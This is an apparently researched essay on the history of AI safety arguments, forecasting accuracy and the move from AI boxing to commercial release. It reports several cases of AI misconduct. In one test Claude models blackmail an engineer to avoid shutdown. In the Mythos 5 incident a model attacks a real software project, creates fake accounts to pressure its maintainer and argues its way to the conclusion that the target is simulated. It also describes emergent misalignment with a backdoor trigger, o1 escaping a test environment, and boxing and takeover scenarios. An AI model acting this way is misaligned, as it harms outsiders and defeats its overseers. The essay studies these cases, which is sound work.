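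The same texts also support Barnett. The 2017 agenda called writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In a talk that year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was with how the goal was stated, because Mickey's instruction "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". He then said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI to the result. Soares later wrote that he had "long said" most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, but in the 2017 talk he divided the work more evenly.

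One of Barnett's quotations gives his argument less support than it seems to. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which, out of context, seems to describe what GPT-4 does. As Bensinger pointed out, the surrounding passage is about programmers who try to find a person's preferences inside an AI's model of that person, and to keep track of them as the model changes from a simple agent to a body made of cells and atoms. Asking a chatbot for its opinion does not locate preferences inside its model in this way.

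MIRI's case never depended on machines being ignorant of human values, but it did present stating those values as a serious difficulty, and a model that interprets ordinary instructions sensibly has removed much of that difficulty. MIRI's clearest mistake was about timing. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he replied that it was well said. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at general science. Barnett suspects that they expected AI to master language just before general AI arrived, too late to help align it. MIRI therefore had no plan for years in which machines understood people quite well and were still weak enough to study and retrain.

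Christiano has a better claim to have expected this. He recalls writing repeatedly, between 2014 and 2020, that AI systems would be good at predicting what people would rate highly "long before they were catastrophically risky". He worried instead about systems whose proposals were too clever for people to check, and about systems that behaved well until they could get away with behaving badly. He says that by 2017 he also expected that rewarding language models for answers people preferred would work fairly well. He says this forecast shaped his work at OpenAI, but concedes that he did not state it clearly in his public writing.

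Researchers outside MIRI also worried about unstated wishes. Rohin Shah, who entered the field in late 2017, says he first saw the problem as constructing a formula for an AI to maximise, a view he now calls "clearly wrong". He had largely moved away from it by mid-2019. That year he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov wrote about household robots that might break a vase because nobody had thought to tell them not to, and Barnett treats their post as typical of the time. Shah warns against reading too much into papers written for other machine-learning researchers, because reviewers would not accept some of the real reasons for the work. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who rejected a technically sound paper because it was motivated by the safety of general AI.

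### A small amount of bad training

The experiments since 2025 have been more informative than the quotations because they measure what models do with their knowledge. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took language models that companies had already trained to behave well and trained them further on a narrow task, writing code with security holes. The models then began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to the summary in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, the models encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans, and made sexist remarks.

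According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The apparent reason for writing the insecure code made the difference. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. Its wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

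Before publishing, the team described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the outcome. Owain Evans, a team member, told 80,000 Hours that people did not expect the result, and that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. He called it a "little survey", so it cannot show how widespread the surprise was. It is still better evidence than most recollections, because the respondents answered before they knew the result.

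In an April 2025 talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans suggested that the training rewards malice in one area while nothing pushes the model to stay good elsewhere. He reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. A critic on LessWrong disputed the size of the effect, noting that the follow-up study got misaligned answers only 6% of the time when it repeated the original test on Qwen-2.5, an open model. The critic argued that the larger figures depended on hand-picked questions.

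Even at 6%, the result bears on pointing, because the trainers aimed at one narrow habit and changed the model's behaviour in general. It does not suggest that the models lacked knowledge, because a model that could not tell a malicious programmer from a teacher would have reacted to both sets of code in the same way. If a little training on one kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds too, good behaviour may be similarly connected, and a little of the right training might spread just as far.

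### Training a model on reasons

Anthropic has since had some success with such training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a test on which older Claude models had done badly. In the test, the model plays an AI agent in a fictional company and has an incentive to do something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that the models were falling back on what they had learned from stories about AI, because nearly all of their safety training had been ordinary chat.

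The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the test. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of such data brought it to about 1%. The team then got the same improvement from one twenty-eighth as much data, using conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test.

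To make the advice data, the team had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A critic of Barnett had asked for a specific way to use a model's grasp of values to solve part of the alignment problem. This method is one, because it uses the model's ability to judge answers to produce better data for training how a model acts. The result is the best evidence so far that pointing a model at human values is easier than MIRI's texts suggested, at least for models of this strength.

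It tells us less about whether a model cares about human values. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They worried that such a model might recite the constitution without internalizing it. Models that remembered more of it also behaved better, which is reassuring. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. The researchers also say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do catastrophic harm.

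### An attack the model could recognise as harmful

Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 when one of its later models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the model's hacking skills with an exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted.

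The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated in its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. The researchers recreated the situation without internet access, up to the point just before the model submitted the code. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

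After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. When left to continue, it attacked anyway, and did so in every observed run even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

This result bears most directly on whether the model cares. If the attacks continue at the same rate while the model's stated view of the facts changes, a false belief cannot fully explain them. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The strength of this finding depends on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

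The answers were not always reliable. For example, when asked about the maintainer, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the person was part of the exercise, though many real programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They think the model reasoned towards whichever conclusion would let it finish its task.

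Anthropic found something similar in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. These findings complicate Barnett's proposal, which depends on being able to ask a model what is good and trust the answer. Barnett himself had said that a model could understand values but fail to provide a usable function if it lied or stayed silent.

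The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better motives and how much from recognising the test.

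## Forecasts of the pace of progress

People still argue over what MIRI expected of language models, largely because its writers seldom attached dates or numbers to their expectations. From 2016 on, other people published forecasts precise enough to score. Until about 2022, most of these badly underestimated what language models would soon be able to do. By 2025 that error had nearly disappeared, but forecasters who predicted test scores correctly still misjudged money and public opinion.

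### Two contests before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. He asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how well the best AI would do on several tests a year later. One test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from sources such as graduate entrance exams. Another, MATH, has problems from contests for strong high-school students. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on it. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported the results in 2023.

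| Test | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. They had some reason to, since the test's creators had written that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that real progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the contest's tests, a measure of robustness, which was the test most closely related to safety.

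In mid-2022, Steinhardt again forecast scores, this time for July 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were near the middle of what he had thought likely.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the specialists had been less wrong about AI. On average, they had given a 21% chance to the progress that AI went on to make on MATH and a 25% chance to its progress on MMLU, while the superforecasters had given 9% and 7%.

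Neither group foresaw how much companies would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. A reader of the post checked the tournament's report and found that the experts had started with much higher forecasts but lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. On this question, the discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

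### The Olympiad bet

After their debate in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question about the near future on which they disagreed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best high-school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano wrote down the terms in February 2022. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, below 4%.

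In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano, though Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

One common way to score a forecast is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. The same formula measures a language model's error in predicting the next word. The table includes both groups from the 2022 tournament, which had a question about Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky stated only limits on their probabilities, so the table uses those limits to calculate their scores.

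| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Tournament specialists | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |

Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would have scored 1 bit, better than all of them. Yudkowsky leads Christiano by 1 bit because he had thought the result twice as likely. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have led by only log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits. Someone who had found their two pictures of AI equally plausible should have shifted only modestly, to odds of two to one for Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky himself had been prepared to put the chance of gold as low as about one in six.

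### Why the survey of 2016 looks better

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers, and 352 replied. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with events up to 2023 and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The researchers' median forecasts covered 32 milestones. Six milestones came earlier than forecast and six came later, but only one, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Their median forecast for AI writing a high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

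Part of this success comes from errors that cancelled out. AI could transcribe speech, write simple Python programs and answer open-ended factual questions four or five years sooner than the researchers had expected. Progress on StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry was slower than they had expected. These errors balance in an overall count, but the milestones reached early were the ones that mattered for what came next. Steinhardt's tests of mathematics and general knowledge included no tasks like folding laundry to offset the faster-than-expected progress of language models.

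Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers predicted and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast for winning at that level was 2027. ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey closed, but the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

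Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a delay that sounded reasonable. If people always say that a fairly hard task is about six years away, and it happens in 2023, those asked in 2016 will look prescient and those asked in 2022 will look foolish. The answers partly fit this pattern, because the median milestone moved three years further into the future over the six years between the surveys. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a lot. In 2016 the median date for machines that outdo human workers at every task was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead.

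The timing of the grading also helped the 2016 group, because Alexander could only count milestones that AI had reached, or was forecast to reach, by 2023. The group had forecast that AI would first prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and nobody could mark that wrong at the time. That date already looks much too late. Researchers surveyed in 2022 moved it to 2037, and by mid-2026 language models had produced new results on open problems.

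### Test scores, revenue and public concern in 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 replies. The respondents' views were much closer to the safety community's than those of the earlier panels. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

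| Question | When asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
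| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, with two almost exact, one too high and two too low. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. They were all wrong about Cybench, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring scrutiny.

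The survey's respondents were much further off on revenue. The starting figure they were given was out of date, since OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and some may have confused the yearly rate in December with the total for the year. Epoch AI doubts that these problems explain most of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

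The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if models gave real help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters underestimated this possibility. They overestimated public concern, which a few expected to reach 5% or more because of lost jobs and worry about safety.

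The people most convinced that AI would transform the world still expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they actually earned. Patel had suggested that models become more impressive as quickly as people who expect fast progress predict, but more useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him, except possibly on revenue. Christiano's picture of AI as a typical fast-growing industry has also held up better on revenue than Yudkowsky's doubts about AI's economic value.

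### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with dated events rather than a list of scores. In it, a leading company automates its coding in early 2027, and AI reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because progress could be delayed by many years and could not come much sooner. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the date the group expected.

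In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its story. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, the story predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after the story came out. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April and reached $500 billion in October, after six months. The pace was therefore between a third and a half, and the group put it at 0.44.

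Across all categories, progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate. The group had predicted that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.

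The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, members of the group explained that since writing the story they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. It had grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from that lower starting point. By the time of the discussion, revenue had moved further ahead of their prediction.

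In the story, 21 months pass between publication and the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 32 months, so the automation of coding would move to about the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029.

The group's own forecasts have moved more than that arithmetic suggests. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers slipped to late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's slipped to early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. The forecasts lengthened in a slow year and shortened after a fast winter, so they partly reflect how fast AI had recently been progressing.

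The group was grading its own predictions, so an assessment by people who had expected slower progress is a useful check. In 2025, forecasters at the company FutureSearch used the same forecasting models and concluded that superhuman programmers would take until about 2032. One of them wrote in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the story had seemed farfetched and that parts of it now looked "scarily close". In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this had happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The forecaster still moved the forecast only one year earlier, to 2031.

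### Matthews's defence of the forecasters

Dylan Matthews had been one of the critics. After attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, he wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poor. Matthews (2026) says in *The AI people have been right a lot* that this was plainly a mistake. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try.

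Matthews also cites recent numerical forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from the same circles, were very accurate about 2025 and erred mostly by expecting too little revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people found absurd. When Matthews wrote, investment for the year was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

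Matthews is not a neutral judge, because he now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy. He also picked people who had done well. Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, and somebody will finish near the top of any large group. But the median respondent also did well on capabilities. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong.

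The critics' record is harder to judge because few of them registered forecasts. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, has said that the progress caught him completely off guard. In the 2022 tournament, the fairest comparison available, the specialists' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', though still too cautious. The record on capability supports Matthews, because the community often underestimated the pace of progress but the outsiders who gave numbers usually did so by more.

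Some members of the AI safety community have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had thought that by August 2025 models might manage programming tasks that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) conceded that progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

### METR's measurements in November 2026

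Greenblatt was using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do many tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long these people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR (2026) warned that the time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under 2 hours to more than 20.

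METR's first data set, released in March 2025, showed that the best models' time horizon was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026). At that rate, it would have reached about three hours by February 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR had revised its set of tasks by then, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but a forecast that simply extended the published trend would have been far too low.

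AI 2027 was roughly on schedule by this measure. When the AI Futures Project graded the story in February 2026, the time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the model behind the story. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure. The gains were clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).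 Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training by reward has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as in choosing what to research next.

Yet AI already seems to be speeding up research. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this a probability below 4%. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to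 replace all its human researchers with AI, unless somebody deliberately slows the work.

That change of view depends mostly on one estimate, which outsiders cannot check. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

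## Commercial release instead of isolation

Even forecasters who predicted AI's test scores well in 2025 expected far less revenue than AI companies earned. Earlier writers mostly left revenue out. They imagined a small team building a powerful AI in private, with the danger beginning when it got out. So one of the community's longest-running subjects was AI boxing, which means keeping such a system isolated from the internet and the outside world. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and charged for access.

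### Whether a box would hold

Boxing usually came up as an objection from people who had just heard that AI might be dangerous. They asked why its makers could not seal it in a room and talk to it only through a screen. Yudkowsky answered that an AI much smarter than a person would persuade someone to let it out, however secure the room was.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this on two people who doubted it. He played the AI and the doubter played a gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could refuse to open the box for any reason or none. If Yudkowsky failed, he would pay $10 in the first test and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. In his email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he said he was keeping the conversations secret because readers would otherwise tell themselves that the argument would not have worked on them. He also called the results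 "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair because there were only two volunteers and little money was at stake.

Other writers proposed designs for the box, which Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). One proposal was to ask only questions that a person could eventually answer unaided, such as which of two possible cancer treatments to study first. Others were to wipe the AI's memory after each job, or to mix in questions with known answers to catch it lying. The philosopher David Chalmers considered putting the AI inside a sealed simulation, but objected that an AI is useless unless it affects the outside world somehow, and that even watching it lets information out. Sotala and Yampolskiy found a rough consensus that boxing might gain some time with weaker systems but would fail against a superintelligence.

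The community's writers were not relying on boxes, but both sides of the argument mostly assumed that the people in charge would want to keep an AI boxed. Companies instead released their systems, mainly for money. Yudkowsky wanted to test persuasion alone, so his rules even barred the person playing the AI from offering the gatekeeper real money.

### From paid access to agents

Isolation was never normal practice in AI research. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews and describes a field in which scientists routinely put their code and trained models online so that others could check and build on the work. Shevlane wrote that these systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people saw them as scientific objects rather than hazardous machines. OpenAI broke with this custom in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 in stages,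 smallest version first, because it worried about misuse such as fake news. An undergraduate reproduced the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it.

In June 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, keeping the model on its own servers and letting customers send it text and receive the continuation. OpenAI soon began charging by the amount of text. This was more cautious than offering the model as a free download, because OpenAI could see how people used it and cut off anyone who abused it. But the model was far from isolated, since customers could connect its output to their own software and OpenAI wanted as many good customers as it could get.

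ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, free to anyone who signed up. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let the model search the web, run code and use other companies' services, for example to order groceries. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could look at a computer screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to book tables and fill in forms. Agents that write and run software on a programmer's machine spread quickly that year.

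The number of users grew as fast as the list of permissions. Altman reported a million users five days after ChatGPT's launch and 100 million a week by November 2023. The weekly figure passed 800 million in October 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion total weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the next month that its Gemini app had more than a billion users a month. AI chat had become one of the most widely used products in the world, whereas in the boxing debate one wary gatekeeper was supposed to sit at a text-only terminal.

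Testers still use closed environments, and models sometimes escape them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without needing to escape, because its testers had left its internet access on.

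### How each release paid for the next

The first step is that an unreliable system can still earn money. Whether Yudkowsky's comparison of GPT-3 to an unreliable self-driving car holds depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V*, checking the output costs *c*, and a failure does damage *L*. The average gain from using it once is

*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*

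Two examples with invented numbers show how an unreliable model can still be worth using when people can check its output. In the first, a model drafts business letters. A usable draft is worth $10, checking each draft costs $2, and a bad draft is discarded at no further cost. Even if only 60% of the drafts are usable, the average gain is $4 a draft. In the second, a car completes 99% of its trips. Each completed trip is worth $10, but nobody checks the car's decisions, and a failure does $10,000 of damage, so the car loses about $90 a trip on average. Yudkowsky was right about the car, but much office work is more like drafting the letters.

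A commenter on Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* thought commercial release was the main thing the community had missed. The commenter expected businesses to adopt AI at about the lowest level of competence that turned a profit. AI art, for example, might be worse than the typical human artist's and still be everywhere because it costs pennies. In the commenter's view, MIRI had concentrated on the last AI anyone would build and paid little attention to the mediocre ones before it.

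In the second step, the income persuades investors and rich technology companies to pay for most of a bigger model. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. The $650 billion or more of infrastructure investment expected for 2026 was over twenty times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Most of that money is a bet on future customers. A company that isolated its best model would have no sales to show such investors, and because each improvement takes so much computing power, its model would soon be worse than its competitors' models.

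In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argued that if a firm's competitors let AI run more of their business, the firm would have to do the same or lose out. He expected large, established firms to hesitate, because they had a lot to lose from a malfunction, and start-ups to take the risk in order to overtake them. Something like this happened with chatbots. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it to limited trials. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

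Customers also come to depend on the product. Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrated this with APACHE, a program that advised doctors. As the medical profession came to trust it, doctors might begin to follow its recommendations automatically, and anyone who disagreed would have to justify going against it. The program would in effect be making the decisions while doctors remained formally in charge. Language models also create a simpler dependence, because thousands of companies have built products on them that stop working if the model becomes unavailable.

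The last step was the move from tools to agents. In 2011 Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI should be, and probably would be, a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Language models were sold in roughly this form until 2023, so he predicted the first products better than Yudkowsky, whose scenario involved autonomous agents.

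*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern first published in 2016, explained why isolation would not last. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, improving the machine can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor causes half the delay can never run at more than twice its present speed.

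The pressure also grows as the machine improves. Say a model takes ten minutes to write a piece of code and a programmer takes ten minutes to review it. If the next model needs only one minute, the review takes ten of the eleven minutes, so the programmer now accounts for most of the delay. Gwern's real-world example was "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

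Gwern allowed that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow the change or stop it in places. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, and for how long, learns more from the same effort. He therefore doubted that any agreement to build only tools would be stable. MIRI's *Aren't AIs just tools?* now describes similar motives, saying that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

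### The warning and its readers

Much of this was in print years before GPT-3. Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote a survey with a section titled "Oracles are likely to be released". Oracles are AIs that only answer questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy reasoned that most owners would be tempted to let an oracle act for itself, because they would get far more out of it that way.

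Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes were high, opponents were competing and speed mattered. They drew their evidence from software already in use. Trading programs bought and sold within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each deal. The US military planned to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where they order each attack, to "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene.

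Sotala's 2016 posts questioned the assumption behind the boxing debate that the people who built an AI would want to keep it confined. A box is useful only if they do, and one careful team achieves little if another later releases its own AI. The first reason he gave for releasing an AI was profit. Builders might also feel that an AI deserved its freedom, believe (rightly or wrongly) that theirs was safe, or be desperate enough to try anything. He doubted that the risk of losses would hold companies back for long. A software fault had cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, yet the industry still trusted its programs with enormous sums.

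He brought these ideas together in a book chapter, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). In his account, escape is only one way an AI could become autonomous. People could also release it voluntarily, or it could stay confined but give advice that nobody dares to ignore. In a scenario he called "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to narrow AI systems, and upgrades slowly turn some of these into general ones. People know this is risky, but the systems are profitable, and by then people have built a great deal around them.

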